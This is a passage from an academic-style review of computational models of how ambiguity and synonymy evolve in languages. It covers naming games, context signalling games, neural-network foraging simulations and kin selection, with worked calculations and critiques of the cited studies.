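Another possibility is that the simulations on rings stopped too early. Baronchelli (2017) explains in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* that neighbours on a ring quickly agree, but the boundaries between groups with different words then move slowly. The number of rounds needed for everyone to agree grows roughly as *N*³, compared with *N*^1.5 if anyone can meet anyone. For 100 agents, that is about 1,000,000 rounds against 1,000, up to constant factors. In the ambiguity game, 300,000 rounds spread over 128 meanings come to only about 2,300 per meaning. This might be enough if anyone can meet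 anyone, but is probably far too few on a ring where agents talk only to close neighbours.

The radius of 50 is harder to interpret. If agents can talk to anyone within that distance, then every agent on a ring of 100 can talk to every other, and the three phases should have remained. If they can talk only to agents exactly 50 places away, each has one possible partner, and the population splits into 50 isolated pairs. In either case, we learn little about populations in which each person talks to many others but not to everyone.

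### Why the energy is lowest in the middle

Vera and colleagues also tried to connect the game with the least-effort model. They took the language that the population had reached at each value of ℘ and computed its energy as

Ω(℘) = ℘H(R|S) + (1 − ℘)H(S).

The energy was lowest near ℘ = 0.5, close to the transition. They suggest that this could reconcile models in which populations organise themselves with models that minimise energy. However, they computed the curve from only one starting condition and, more seriously, the formula has the weights the wrong way round.

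A high λ leads to precise words in the least-effort model, whereas a high ℘ makes speakers prefer ambiguous ones, so ℘ corresponds to 1 − λ. The formula, however, uses ℘ in place of λ, as the weight on the hearer's cost.

This alone produces a minimum near the middle. With 128 words and 128 meanings, each cost is at most 7 bits, which is rescaled to 1. When ℘ is low, the population has a full lexicon. If that lexicon is close to one-to-one, H(S) is about 1 and H(R|S) about 0, so Ω ≈ 1 − ℘, which falls as ℘ rises. When ℘ is high, the population has a single word, so H(S) is about 0 and H(R|S) about 1. Then Ω ≈ ℘, which rises with ℘. The two lines meet at ℘ = 0.5.

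| ℘ | Language | Energy with ℘ on the hearer's cost | Energy with ℘ on the speaker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Full lexicon | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Full lexicon | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | Any lexicon without synonyms | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Single word | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | Single word | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All lexicons without synonyms tie at ℘ = 0.5, so a population that jumped straight from a full lexicon to a single word at that point would produce the same minimum without passing through a human-like language.

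If ℘ weights the speaker's cost instead, the minimum becomes a maximum, as the last column shows. The game then agrees with the least-effort model in the outer phases, since the population reaches the best lexicon for its weight. With the weights that Vera and colleagues used, the population reaches the worst of the lexicons without synonyms. At ℘ = 0.1, for example, the full lexicon has an energy of 0.9, while a single word would have only 0.1.

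A curve across values of ℘ can't show that a population minimises anything, because each point uses different weights. A better test would keep ℘ fixed and follow the energy over time. *Modeling the decentralized optimization of communicative energy* (2020), a follow-up by the same research groups, reports in its abstract that populations with Zipfian languages evolve towards the minimum of communicative energy.

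Near ℘ = 0.5, however, the energy would fall in any case. In the starting lexicons of the earlier simulations, speakers use nearly all 128 words about equally often, so H(S) is close to 7 bits. Each word has about 64 meanings, so H(R|S) is about 6 bits. With equal weights, the energy starts at about 6.5 bits, or 0.93 in rescaled units. Without synonyms, it is 3.5 bits, or 0.5, whatever the lexicon. The naming game's deletion rule removes synonyms no matter how speakers choose their words, so a fall of this size would not show that the population had balanced speakers' and hearers' costs.

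### A hearer who never has to interpret

The speaker's choice rule produces both regimes. In the hearer-centred regime, speakers prefer precise words, but hearers neither demand them nor reject ambiguous ones. The hearer has no choice rule and bears no explicit cost. It receives the meaning together with the word, so an ambiguous word can't cause a misunderstanding.

The rules don't impose an explicit cost on speakers either, even for remembering 128 words. ℘ stands in for whatever would make speakers care about that burden. The game therefore shows what happens if speakers have a preference in either direction, but not why they would have one.

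Success in the game is also a poor measure of communication. In a single-word language every round succeeds, because both agents have that word for every meaning. But a hearer who had to work out the meaning from the word alone would be right once in 128 attempts.

Ambiguity can disappear without any preference for precise words if hearers have to interpret what they hear. In *Stability and evolution of synonyms and homonyms in signaling game* (2022), agents attach a weight to each word for each object, and each successful communication increases that weight. Suppose one word has a weight of 10 for each of two objects, and another has a weight of 1 for each. Speakers mostly use the first word for either object, so hearers often can't tell which they mean. Then the second word happens to gain a little more weight for one of the objects. When a speaker uses it for that object, the hearer is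 likely to understand, and the success increases its weight further. Over time, each object gets its own word.

In the same simulations, synonyms were very stable. When 1,000 agents started with two words for each of ten objects, both words survived, since a hearer can understand either. The ambiguity game produces the opposite pattern. Its deletion rule removes synonyms, while ambiguous words can spread because they never cause a misunderstanding.

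Ambiguity may also depend on how many words are available. *Language structure in the n-object naming game* (2008) found that ambiguity persisted when agents drew their words from a limited range, and almost vanished when the range was large. Less ambiguity also made communication more efficient. In the ambiguity game, 128 words are just enough for 128 meanings, so a population can avoid ambiguity only by using every word for a different meaning.

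### When only one party updates

After a success in the naming game, both agents delete every word except the one just used. In *Role of feedback and broadcasting in the naming game*, Baronchelli (2011) tested what happens if only the speaker or only the hearer does so, leaving the rule for failures unchanged. The number of rounds before everyone agreed still grew roughly as *N*^1.5 with population size *N* when only the hearer deleted words, but roughly as *N*² when only the speaker did. A population 100 times as large would therefore need about 1,000 times as many rounds in the first case and 10,000 times as many in the second.

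The reason lies in the last stage of the game, when usually only two words remain, A and B. Some agents have only A, some have only B, and a share *n*_AB has both. Let *m* be A's lead, meaning the share of agents with only A minus the share with only B. Baronchelli derives equations in which the lead changes on average as

d*m*/d*t* = *k* × *n*_AB × *m*,

where *k* depends on who updates. If *k* is positive, the leading word tends to extend its lead.

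Three effects make up *k*:

- Failures contribute −½. Agents with both words say B half the time, and agents with only A add B when they hear it. If A is in the lead, more agents have only A, so A loses more exclusive users this way than B does.
- Updates by hearers contribute 1. An agent with both words hears the more common word more often, and it then deletes the other.
- Updates by speakers contribute ½. A speaker with both words says each half the time, however common they are. The leading word benefits only because the hearer is more likely to know it, which makes a success more likely.

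| Who updates after a success | *k* | Rounds before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | roughly *N*^1.5 |
| Hearer only | ½ | roughly *N*^1.5 |
| Speaker only | 0 | roughly *N*² |

With speaker-only updating, the two effects cancel out and the leading word has no systematic advantage. A finite population still reaches agreement, but only through chance fluctuations. Hearer-only updating works because each hearer hears a sample of the words the population uses, so its updates favour the more common word.

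But hearer-only updating is less robust than the usual game, in which both parties can update. Baronchelli also let agents skip some of their updates. A very large population still reaches agreement if agents carry out more than a third of their updates in the usual game, or more than half when only hearers can update. Below these thresholds, two words survive. When only speakers can update, the threshold is 1, so even speakers who never skip an update are only at the threshold.

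If only hearers update, speakers don't need to spend effort checking whether anyone understood them, and they can address all their contacts at once. Baronchelli tried this on networks in which a few agents have many contacts. Agreement came faster than in the usual game, with the number of rounds growing roughly as *N*^1.1 instead of *N*^1.4, although agents needed somewhat more memory in large populations.

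In the usual game, well-connected agents mostly act as hearers, and the chance that an agent's word prevails falls in proportion to its number of contacts. When speakers address all their contacts at once, that chance instead rises roughly in proportion to the number of contacts. Only the hearers update, and the speakers with the largest audiences have the most influence over the language.

These results assume that speakers pick their words at random. In the ambiguity game at ℘ = 1, a speaker with both A and B always says the more ambiguous one. If most agents find the same word more ambiguous, speakers' choices could push the population towards it, so speaker-only updating may not be as slow in this game.

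Baronchelli later cautioned that hearer-only updating probably works so well because the minimal naming game excludes ambiguity. If a word can have several meanings, a hearer may recognise it and still pick the wrong meaning, and without feedback neither speaker nor hearer would notice. The ambiguity game avoids this problem only by giving the hearer the meaning along with the word.

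## Ambiguous signals under evolution: signalling games with context and costs

Real hearers seldom get the meaning along with the word, but context often narrows down what the word could mean. Suppose the hearer who has to go north, south, east or west is standing on a road that runs either north–south or east–west, so that only two directions are possible. One word can then mean "north" on the first road and "east" on the second, and another can mean "south" on the first and "west" on the second. Two words are enough to communicate all four directions without error.

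With this two-word lexicon, a hearer who doesn't know the road is left with 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the road removes that uncertainty only if each word's meanings belong to different roads. If one word covered both north and south, a hearer on the north–south road would still have to guess. An error-free language therefore needs at least as many words as there are meanings in the largest context.

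Information of this kind, which reaches the hearer separately from the message, is called a contextual cue. Animals may rely on such cues too. *Evolutionary stability of ambiguity in context signaling games* (Mühlenbernd, 2020) cites putty-nosed monkeys, which use particular series of "hack" calls for an eagle, for baboons fighting nearby and for a falling tree. Mühlenbernd asks which languages a population would evolve if hearers could use context, and if both words and the use of context were costly.

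### Three languages without misunderstandings

Mühlenbernd's signalling game has four words and four equally likely states, which we can treat as the four directions. The hearer also sees the road before choosing a direction. Both players earn 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. A speaker's strategy assigns a word to each direction, so there are 256 possible speaker strategies. A hearer's strategy assigns a direction to each combination of word and road, so there are 65,536 possible hearer strategies.

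The speaker also incurs a cost *c*ₛ for each different word in its strategy. The hearer incurs a cost *c*ₕ for each word that it interprets differently on the two roads, because it then has to look at the road. Similarly, an animal that hears an alarm call meaning either a bird of prey or a snake still has to scan its surroundings before it reacts.

Three types of language avoid all misunderstandings.

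| Direction | Road | Perfect signalling | Partial ambiguity | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | north–south | bim | bim | bim |
| South | north–south | dop | dop | dop |
| East | east–west | lug | bim | bim |
| West | east–west | tav | tav | dop |
| *Speaker's cost* | | 4*c*ₛ | 3*c*ₛ | 2*c*ₛ |
| *Hearer's cost* | | 0 | *c*ₕ | 2*c*ₕ |

Each step to the right saves the speaker the cost of one word and makes the hearer check the road for one more. The hearer's only cost is now effort, because the cue has removed the risk of error.

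Each agent in this game speaks half the time and listens half the time, so on average it bears half of each cost. Its payoff is its success rate minus its costs, and depends on whom it meets.

| Agent's language | Partner: perfect signalling | Partner: partial ambiguity | Partner: full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect signalling | 1 − 2*c*ₛ | 7/8 − 2*c*ₛ | 3/4 − 2*c*ₛ |
| Partial ambiguity | 7/8 − (3*c*ₛ + *c*ₕ)/2 | 1 − (3*c*ₛ + *c*ₕ)/2 | 7/8 − (3*c*ₛ + *c*ₕ)/2 |
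| Full ambiguity | 3/4 − (*c*ₛ + *c*ₕ) | 7/8 − (*c*ₛ + *c*ₕ) | 1 − (*c*ₛ + *c*ₕ) |

The fractions below 1 come from encounters between users of different languages. When a fully ambiguous speaker says "bim" for east or "dop" for west, a hearer who uses perfect signalling takes the words to mean north and south, so it is right only half the time. When the two swap roles, the hearer is always right, provided it understands "lug" and "tav", which its own community never uses. Average success over the two roles is therefore 3/4. Partial ambiguity differs from each extreme in only one word, so its success with either is 7/8.

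### Which language a population reaches

The payoffs below assume a hearer cost of 0.01 and a speaker cost of either 0.01 or 0.09.

| Speaker's price | Agent's language | Partner: perfect | Partner: partial | Partner: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Perfect signalling | 0.98 | 0.855 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | Partial ambiguity | 0.855 | 0.98 | 0.855 |
| 0.01 | Full ambiguity | 0.73 | 0.855 | 0.98 |
| 0.09 | Perfect signalling | 0.82 | 0.695 | 0.57 |
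| 0.09 | Partial ambiguity | 0.735 | 0.86 | 0.735 |
| 0.09 | Full ambiguity | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.90 |

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few agents with a different strategy earn less and so can't spread. All three languages are stable at both cost levels, because agents always do best by matching the majority. A stable language can still leave everyone worse off than another language would. At the higher cost, agents in a population with perfect signalling each earn 0.82. They would each earn 0.90 if everyone switched to full ambiguity, but the first agent to switch would earn only 0.65.

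Where a population ends up therefore depends on where it starts. Mühlenbernd took about 20,000 mixtures of the three languages and let each language grow or shrink according to how its payoff compared with the average. With both costs at 0.01, 39.2% of the starting mixtures led to partial ambiguity and 30.4% to each of the extremes. These shares are the sizes of the languages' basins of attraction.

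Partial ambiguity does better because it is more compatible with the other two languages. If all three are equally common, it has an average payoff of 0.897, compared with 0.855 for each extreme. Mühlenbernd calls a strategy risk dominant if it has the highest average payoff in such an even mixture. The result doesn't depend on the generous assumption that hearers understand words their own community never uses. If they always got those words wrong, success would fall to 1/2 between the two extremes and to 3/4 between partial ambiguity and either extreme, which would double partial ambiguity's lead.

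At the higher cost, full ambiguity has the largest basin. Against perfect signalling alone, it needs just over half the population to take over at the lower cost, but only about 34% at the higher one. Partial ambiguity has the largest basin as long as the two costs differ by less than about 0.03. When the difference is larger, full ambiguity has the largest basin if words cost more than context, and perfect signalling does if context costs more. Only the difference matters, because raising both costs equally lowers the payoff of all three languages by the same amount. Mühlenbernd expects both costs to be tiny compared with the value of being understood, which would keep the difference below 0.03 and make partial ambiguity the most likely outcome.

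Risk dominance doesn't explain where this lead ends. At costs of 0.09 and 0.01, partial ambiguity has a smaller basin than full ambiguity, but its average payoff in an even mixture is still slightly higher (0.777 against 0.775). If risk dominance decided the outcome, partial ambiguity would keep its lead until the cost difference reached about 0.083.

Mühlenbernd also ran simulations in which agents could use any possible strategy. In each of 8,000 runs, 100 agents played one another and tended to copy those who scored better. The costs were set to 0 or 0.01. In half of the runs, agents copied a partner's speaking and listening strategies together, and in the other half they copied them separately. About 45.5% of populations settled on a shared language when the strategies were copied together, and 86.5% when they were copied separately. The shared language was always one of the three types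 above, and partial ambiguity was the most common at every combination of costs.

Counting may account for much of this. There are 144 ways for a speaker to assign words so that a hearer who sees the road can always understand them. Of these, 96 are partially ambiguous, 24 are fully ambiguous and 24 give perfect signalling. A population that picked among these at random would end up with partial ambiguity two thirds of the time, even if partial ambiguity had no payoff advantage.

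Random mutations eventually dislodge any stable language, so one can also ask which language the population returns to most over a very long time as mutations become rare. This test gives a different winner. Mühlenbernd proves that it is full ambiguity if words cost more than context and perfect signalling if they cost less, and never partial ambiguity alone. But if the two costs differ by only 0.01, about 48% of the population has to switch to the favoured extreme by chance before selection takes over. In a large population with rare mutations, that could take so long that the basins of attraction are a better guide.

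Mühlenbernd concludes that partial ambiguity divides the effort roughly equally between speaker and hearer when their costs are similar. But in the game, the speaker's cost covers three words and the hearer's covers one use of context. The split is equal only if we exclude the two words that every error-free language needs.

### When only the speaker pays

*Ambiguity in Cooperative Signaling* (Santana, 2014) had already shown that evolution can favour ambiguity when complex strategies are costly for speakers and hearers can combine signals with independent information. In that model, hearers incur no cost for using context. Mühlenbernd reconstructs the argument using only perfect signalling and full ambiguity.

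Suppose everyone starts with four words. Hearers who look at the road do just as well as those who ignore it, so their share can drift upwards by chance. Let *x* be that share and *c* the extra cost of having four words instead of two. A speaker with four words earns 1 − *c*. A speaker with two words is always understood by hearers who look at the road and half the time by the rest, so earns 1/2 + *x*/2. Two words become the better choice once *x* exceeds 1 − 2*c*, which is 94% for a cost of 0.03 and 99% for a cost of 0.005. After that, hearers need to look at the road to understand speakers, and the population moves to full ambiguity and stays there.

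This route requires hearers who understand both languages. Santana (2013), in *Judges’ Queries and Presenter’s Replies*, an online discussion of the project, calls the ability to understand signals one doesn't produce "eavesdropping" and describes it as an intermediate step that lets ambiguous signallers invade. In simulated populations of 1,000, ambiguous signallers took over most of the time even at a cost of 0.005, and more often at higher costs. When populations started from random strategies, ambiguity had very little advantage at a cost of 0.01, but at about 0.1 almost no population moved towards perfect signalling. Without context, perfect signallers always invaded the ambiguous ones.

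Mühlenbernd objects that the basin of attraction of full ambiguity shrinks to zero as the speaker's cost approaches zero. This is true for invasions of a population that already uses perfect signalling, but not for every starting point. With the payoffs above and a tiny cost, a population still reaches full ambiguity if the share of two-word speakers and the share of hearers who use the road add up to more than 1. About half of all possible starting points meet this condition, which fits Santana's finding of little advantage at low costs.

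The more serious objection is that Santana's result depends on context costing nothing to use. If looking at the road has even a small cost, hearers in a four-word population do worse by looking, and selection stops the drift. Both languages are stable when speaker and hearer each bear a cost. If only the hearer bears one, only perfect signalling is stable, and if there are no costs, neither language is stable.

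The cue also has to be reliable. If the hearer misreads the road with probability *q*, a fully ambiguous language fails with probability *q*, while perfect signalling never fails. Full ambiguity then gives everyone a higher payoff only if *q* is smaller than *c*ₛ − *c*ₕ. If *c*ₛ is 0.03 and *c*ₕ is 0.01, the hearer must read the road correctly more than 98% of the time. The smaller the difference between the costs, the more reliable the cue must be.

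Context can preserve ambiguity even in a model where words have no cost. In *When used in context, homonyms can persist in signaling game*, Lipowska, Lipowski and Ferreira simulated agents who favour words that have worked before. Ambiguous words present at the start persisted if the agents had context, but disappeared otherwise. So costs may matter more for how ambiguity begins than for whether it lasts.

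### Ambiguity without context

A hearer doesn't always need to know exactly what the speaker meant. *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes* (O'Connor, 2015) considers states that lie along a line, such as degrees of ripeness or distances to a hawk. A response that suits one state almost suits its neighbours. The payoff falls as the distance between the true state and the hearer's response grows, and each signal in the language has a fixed cost to both players. The best language divides the line into equal segments with one signal each, and the hearer responds as if the state were in the middle of the segment.

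Each added signal shortens the segments by less than the one before but costs the same, so at some point another signal is not worth its cost. If the line has length *L*, there are *n* signals and each unit of error lowers the payoff by one, the average error is about *L*/(4*n*). With a cost of *a* per signal, the players lose *L*/(4*n*) + *an* in total, which is smallest when *n* is about √(*L*/(4*a*)). This formula gives the results in O'Connor's examples. For 100 states, the best number of signals is two if each costs 5, and five if each costs 1. For 1,000 states and a cost of 1, it is 16.

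At the best number of signals, the cost of the signals and the loss from imprecision are about equal. With five signals for 100 states, the signals cost 5 and the hearer's slightly inaccurate responses lose another 5. The speaker and hearer share both losses, so they agree on how many signals to have. They would disagree only if one of them bore more of the signal cost.

O'Connor presents this as a second kind of ambiguity that can exist alongside Santana's. Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for a hawk, whatever its distance, and much the same escape works in every case. "Dangerous", by contrast, can describe a rattlesnake or a scheming co-worker, which call for very different responses, so the hearer needs context to know which is meant.

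In both models each word costs the same, although real words differ in length and difficulty. *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals* (Jäger, 2008) gives each signal its own cost and each event its own probability. The hearer has no context and earns nothing for a guess that is close but wrong. If there are as many signals as events, the evolutionarily stable languages are exactly those with a separate signal for each event.

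Stable signalling systems can be inefficient. Suppose one event occurs 75% of the time and another 25%, and that one signal is free and the other costs 0.1. If the free signal stands for the frequent event, each player earns 0.975 on average. The opposite assignment yields only 0.925 but is equally stable, because a speaker who changed alone would be misunderstood. Selection therefore doesn't guarantee the law of abbreviation.

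A population can also get stuck with an ambiguous language that nobody benefits from. Suppose speakers use the free signal for both events and hearers always take it to mean the frequent one, so that everyone earns 0.75. If hearers would also take the costly signal to mean the frequent event more than 90% of the time, a speaker gains nothing by trying it for the rare event, because it would succeed less than 10% of the time and cost 0.1. The population can escape only by chance. Since nobody uses the costly signal, selection doesn't act on how hearers would interpret it, and their interpretation can drift until the signal becomes worth using. Jäger suggests that something similar may have happened in Proto-Germanic, which lost its long "a" when it merged with long "o" and left the gap unfilled, probably for several centuries.

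Jäger's model also shows that some hearer costs don't affect which languages are stable. A hearer may spend more time on a long signal than on a short one, but can't save that time by interpreting the signal differently. Only the speaker's choice of signal determines this cost, and the speaker doesn't bear it. In Mühlenbernd's game, hearers can avoid the cost of using context by ignoring the context, so their costs do affect the outcome.

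### A hearer who cannot use context

Mühlenbernd's hearer looks at the road to reinterpret the word. Context can also help a hearer without this skill, by limiting what the hearer can do. For example, someone asked to "cut it" while holding a knife will use the knife. In *Context-Dependent Communication Under Environmental Constraints*, Główka, Zubek and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) tested this with small neural networks. In each round, three objects appear at random from a set of nine, which come in three shapes and three colours, and the speaker has to direct the hearer to one of them. The hearer compares each object with the signal separately and usually picks the best match. It can't use the other objects to interpret the signal, but it can choose only among the three that are present.

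One kind of speaker saw only the target, and the other saw all three objects. Speaker and hearer shared a score equal to their accuracy minus a penalty for vocabulary size. The measure of size, like H(S), depends on how evenly speakers use their signals. Without the penalty, both kinds of speaker developed unambiguous signals and reached almost 100% accuracy, so context alone did not produce ambiguity. The table gives the results with the penalty. Its last column shows the best accuracy a hearer could achieve from the signal alone when choosing among all nine objects.

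| Speaker sees | Penalty | Vocabulary size | Accuracy | Best accuracy from signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.05 | 2.55 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| All three objects | 0.05 | 2.09 | 0.973 | 0.84 |
| Target only | 0.1 | 1.94 | 0.937 | 0.78 |
| All three objects | 0.1 | 1.44 | above 0.88 | 0.49 |

With the higher penalty, speakers who saw all the objects mostly managed with four signals for nine objects. In one run, the speaker nearly always used the same signal for a yellow triangle, but switched to another about half the time when a green triangle was also present. The speaker was adapting to the objects the hearer could choose from, and the hearer needed no skill in disambiguation.

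Even speakers who saw only the target could use some ambiguous signals with little loss of accuracy. If the target shares a signal with another object, that object is present in only a quarter of the rounds, and the hearer then still guesses right half the time. A language with seven signals for nine objects, in which two signals cover two objects each, would therefore be about 94% accurate, close to the 93.7% in the table.

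Główka and colleagues conclude that pressure to reduce the vocabulary is enough to produce context-dependent communication when the speaker knows the hearer's options. The results support this, but they don't show that context-dependent communication benefited the pair. With the higher penalty, the average joint score was 0.744 when the speaker saw all the objects and 0.743 when it saw only the target. With the lower penalty, the scores were 0.869 and 0.872, respectively. The gain from the smaller vocabulary was about equal to the loss from the additional errors. If only the speaker had benefited from the smaller vocabulary, it would have gained overall, while the hearer would have had the additional errors without the benefit.

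### What pairs of people chose

Mühlenbernd, Wacewicz and Żywiczyński (2022), in *The Evolution of Ambiguity in Sender–Receiver Signaling Games*, compared simulated agents with pairs of people who played a context-signalling game over many rounds. The game has three states, three signals and two cues. It resembles the situation of a monkey that faces three predators, one that hunts only by day, one only by night and one at any time. The first two predators can share a signal without error, because the hearer knows whether it is day or night. An ambiguous language therefore needs only two signals, whereas perfect signalling needs three.

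In the simulations, error-free ambiguous languages and perfect signalling emerged equally often, as counting alone would predict. There are six ways to give the three predators different signals, and six ways to give the day and night predators a shared signal and the third predator a different one. Human pairs, however, clearly preferred perfect signalling.

Mühlenbernd's earlier analysis offers one explanation. Remembering a third signal takes hardly any effort, while checking the cue takes some attention in every round. If the speaker's cost is close to zero and the hearer's is not, perfect signalling is the only stable language. But the participants already spoke languages in which different things usually have different names, and they may have expected the same here. An experiment that made a third signal hard to remember could separate the two explanations, because people would then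 move towards ambiguity if effort guided their choice, but not if habit did.

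## Populations in which one side gains more or learns faster

In the signalling games above, speaker and hearer earn the same reward when a signal works and differ only in their costs. In other cases, one may gain more from communication or learn faster than the other. These differences are easy to mistake for a difference in costs, but either can change the language even if speaking and listening have no cost.

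### Signals that help only the hearer

Suppose an animal sees a mushroom in the distance but can't tell whether it is edible, while a second animal is close enough to tell. A signal from the second animal would help the first but bring the sender no benefit. Cangelosi and Parisi (1998), in *The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks*, simulated this situation to find out whether useful signals could evolve anyway.

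Each of their organisms lives on a grid of 400 cells with ten edible and ten poisonous mushrooms. It senses the direction of the nearest mushroom, but can see what the mushroom looks like only from an adjacent cell. Eating an edible mushroom adds 10 units of energy and eating a poisonous one removes 11. After 750 steps, the 20 organisms out of 100 with the most energy have five offspring each. Each offspring inherits its parent's neural network, with random changes to 10% of the connections.

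The network receives the mushroom's direction, its appearance if visible, and any signal from another organism. These inputs feed five hidden units, which control the organism's movements and the signals it sends. At every step, the program picks another organism at random to be the speaker. The speaker sees the mushroom close up and sends a signal of three binary digits. Neither the signal nor the hearer's response changes the speaker's energy.

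After 1,000 generations, populations without signals averaged a little over 150 units of energy. Populations with evolved signals averaged more than 250, about as much as populations that received a ready-made code from the researchers. In one run, most organisms came to use 010 for edible mushrooms and 110 for poisonous ones.

Cangelosi and Parisi explain the useful signals as a by-product of categorisation. To eat the right mushrooms, an organism needs hidden units that respond differently to edible and poisonous ones. The same units drive its signals, so the signals tend to differ between the two kinds too. The best evidence comes from a population in which nobody heard the signals. The signals still became more informative, with the main improvement at about generation 450, when energy also rose sharply. In the populations that did use signals, energy and language quality correlated at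 0.71, but this is weaker evidence because good signals also raise energy directly.

### Why useful signals collapsed

Mirolli and Parisi (2005), in *How can we explain the emergence of a language*, returned to the problem in a simpler world and got a different result. The hearer starts at one end of a corridor of 11 cells, with a mushroom in the last cell that it can see only from the adjacent cell. A randomly chosen speaker stands beside the mushroom and sends a signal. The hearer loses 1 unit of energy with each step, gains 30 from an edible mushroom, and loses 5 from a poisonous one. The speaker neither gains nor loses energy by signalling.

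Every organism faces 210 edible and 210 poisonous mushrooms. With perfect signals, it walks ten steps to each edible mushroom and stays still for the poisonous ones, which earns 210 × (30 − 10) = 4,200 units. Without signals, its best strategy is to walk nine steps towards every mushroom and then look. This wastes nine steps on each poisonous mushroom and leaves 2,310 units, or 55% of the maximum.

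In ten runs, the populations averaged only about 65%, and each run went through the same cycle. At first, organisms ignored signals and earned about 55%. The signals meanwhile became more informative, as in the earlier simulation. Hearers began to rely on them, and energy rose quickly. Then signal quality suddenly fell, misled hearers lost energy, and organisms evolved to ignore signals again.

Mirolli and Parisi attribute the collapse to cheats, which benefit from other organisms' good signals while sending misleading ones. As a rough calculation, if one organism in a population of 100 reverses its signals, each of the others hears it in about four of its own 420 trials. A hearer loses 20 units by missing an edible mushroom and nine by walking to a poisonous one before seeing what it is, so each of the others loses about 60 units in a lifetime. The cheat loses nothing because it never hears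 its own signals. Its lead is only about 1.5% of the maximum, but selection in this simulation first subtracts the worst organism's score, which magnifies small differences.

The collapse comes from a conflict of interests. The speaker's effort can't explain it, because a misleading signal takes no less effort than an informative one. Cheats spread because selection depends on how well they do relative to the organisms they mislead.

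It is also not enough that every organism both speaks and listens. Agents in Mühlenbernd's game take both roles too, but the speaker earns 1 whenever the hearer chooses correctly. In the corridor, an organism's success as a hearer depends entirely on how well others speak.

### What kept a useful language in place

Mirolli and Parisi tested three conditions under which such a language might last, one of which was kinship. They varied the probability that the speaker was the hearer's full sibling. As it rose, the language improved and the organisms had more energy. The results at 1% were practically the same as with random speakers, but those at 10% were already close to those at 100%. Siblings share many genes, so a gene for good signalling helps copies of itself in the hearer.

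Kinship between speaker and hearer doesn't guarantee that good communication will evolve. Mirolli and Parisi cite a simulation by Marocco and colleagues in which robot arms had to categorise objects by touch. The speaker was always the hearer's parent, yet a good communication system evolved in only seven of ten runs.

In another condition, organisms learned from their parents. They were born with random networks and inherited only "docility", the number of times they practised imitating a parent before adulthood. An organism with low docility learned neither to forage nor to signal. Docility rose almost to its maximum, and energy did too. The language became much better than in the original simulation, and its quality correlated with docility at 0.967.

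This works because the same gene controls how well an organism learns to forage and how well it learns to signal, so an organism can't inherit a tendency to learn only what benefits it. The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of docility, likewise assumed that individuals can't judge how much each thing they learn adds to their fitness. If learners could choose what to learn, cheating might return. The explanation is also incomplete, because children copy their own parents imperfectly, and a family could in principle drift into misleading signals and pass them on without becoming less docile. This evidently did not happen often enough to ruin the language.

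In the last condition, organisms talked to themselves. The speaker gave its signal once and left, and the hearer had to repeat the signal to itself at every step to remember it, so a bad speaker also misled itself. Average energy varied between 78% and 95% of the maximum, compared with 50% to 80% when the speaker kept repeating the signal. Of the three conditions, this one most directly aligns the interests of speaker and hearer, because they are sometimes the same organism.

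The 1998 populations kept a useful language without any of these conditions. Mirolli and Parisi argue that categorisation explains why one organism uses its signals consistently, but that organisms must also be genetically similar for a whole population to use the same signals. They suggest that the earlier population was more genetically alike and say that preliminary results support this.

The breeding rules give the explanation mixed support. In the 1998 study, each organism had four siblings among the other 99, so about 4% of its speakers were siblings. In the 2005 study, each couple had two offspring at a time, so the figure was about 1% unless the program chose the same couple again. The larger share of siblings in 1998 favours the explanation. But 10% of each offspring's connections were changed in 1998, compared with 0.1% on average in 2005, which would have made the earlier population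 less alike. The tasks and selection methods differed too, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

In the abstract of *Producer biases and kin selection in the evolution of communication*, Mirolli (2010) reports that biases in speakers can make them start sending useful signals spontaneously, and that communication among kin can then keep the signals useful.

### Whose success counts

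Human languages have many ambiguous words but few exact synonyms. In 2003, the linguist James Hurford proposed an explanation based on whose success matters for reproduction. His simulated agents inherited word-learning strategies that differed in how far they tolerated synonyms and ambiguity. When reproduction depended on how often a speaker got its message across, the population evolved to avoid synonyms but tolerate ambiguity. The opposite happened when reproduction depended on how often a hearer interpreted words correctly.

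The choices that each party faces suggest why. A speaker starts with a meaning and chooses a word. Suppose hearers take "bim" to mean north 80% of the time and "dop" to mean north 60% of the time. A speaker who always says "bim" for north succeeds 80% of the time, while one who alternates between the two words succeeds 70% of the time, so using a synonym lowers the speaker's score. But if "bim" is also the speaker's best word for east, the speaker has no reason to avoid the ambiguity.

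A hearer starts with a word and chooses a meaning. Suppose speakers who say "bim" mean north 80% of the time and east 20% of the time. A hearer who always chooses north is right 80% of the time. One who matches the speakers' proportions is right only 68% of the time, so giving the word two meanings makes the hearer less accurate. But if speakers also use "dop" mainly for north, the hearer does best to interpret both words as north.

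Hurford concluded that the speaker's success mattered more than the hearer's in the evolution of language. Human languages have few synonyms and many ambiguous words, which fits this conclusion but isn't strong evidence for it, because Zipf's force of unification could produce the same pattern. Nor does the pattern show that speakers were saving effort, because ambiguity survives in Hurford's simulation even though fitness there depends only on communication.

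The effect of rewarding only the hearer also depends on what agents inherit. In the corridor, they inherit the networks that produce their signals, so selection can favour misleading signals. Hurford's agents inherit a way of learning words, which probably gives them fewer ways to cheat.

### A price without a conflict

A language can also fail to develop when speaker and hearer share every gain and loss. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, analyse a game in which the speaker can either send a signal or do something else that earns the pair a fixed reward *u*. The pair also earns 1 if the hearer guesses the state correctly. Each time the speaker signals, the pair gives up *u*.

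If the state is one of four directions and *u* is 0.25, a pair that never communicates earns 0.25 plus a one-in-four chance of 1, or 0.5 on average. Perfect signalling earns 1. A new code that leads to the right direction only 40% of the time earns 0.4 whenever the speaker uses it, so an optimiser that keeps the higher-scoring strategy will reject it in favour of silence. In general, with *k* equally likely states, a new code can replace the best silent strategy only if its accuracy exceeds *u* + 1/*k*. If signalling were free, any improvement over chance would be enough.

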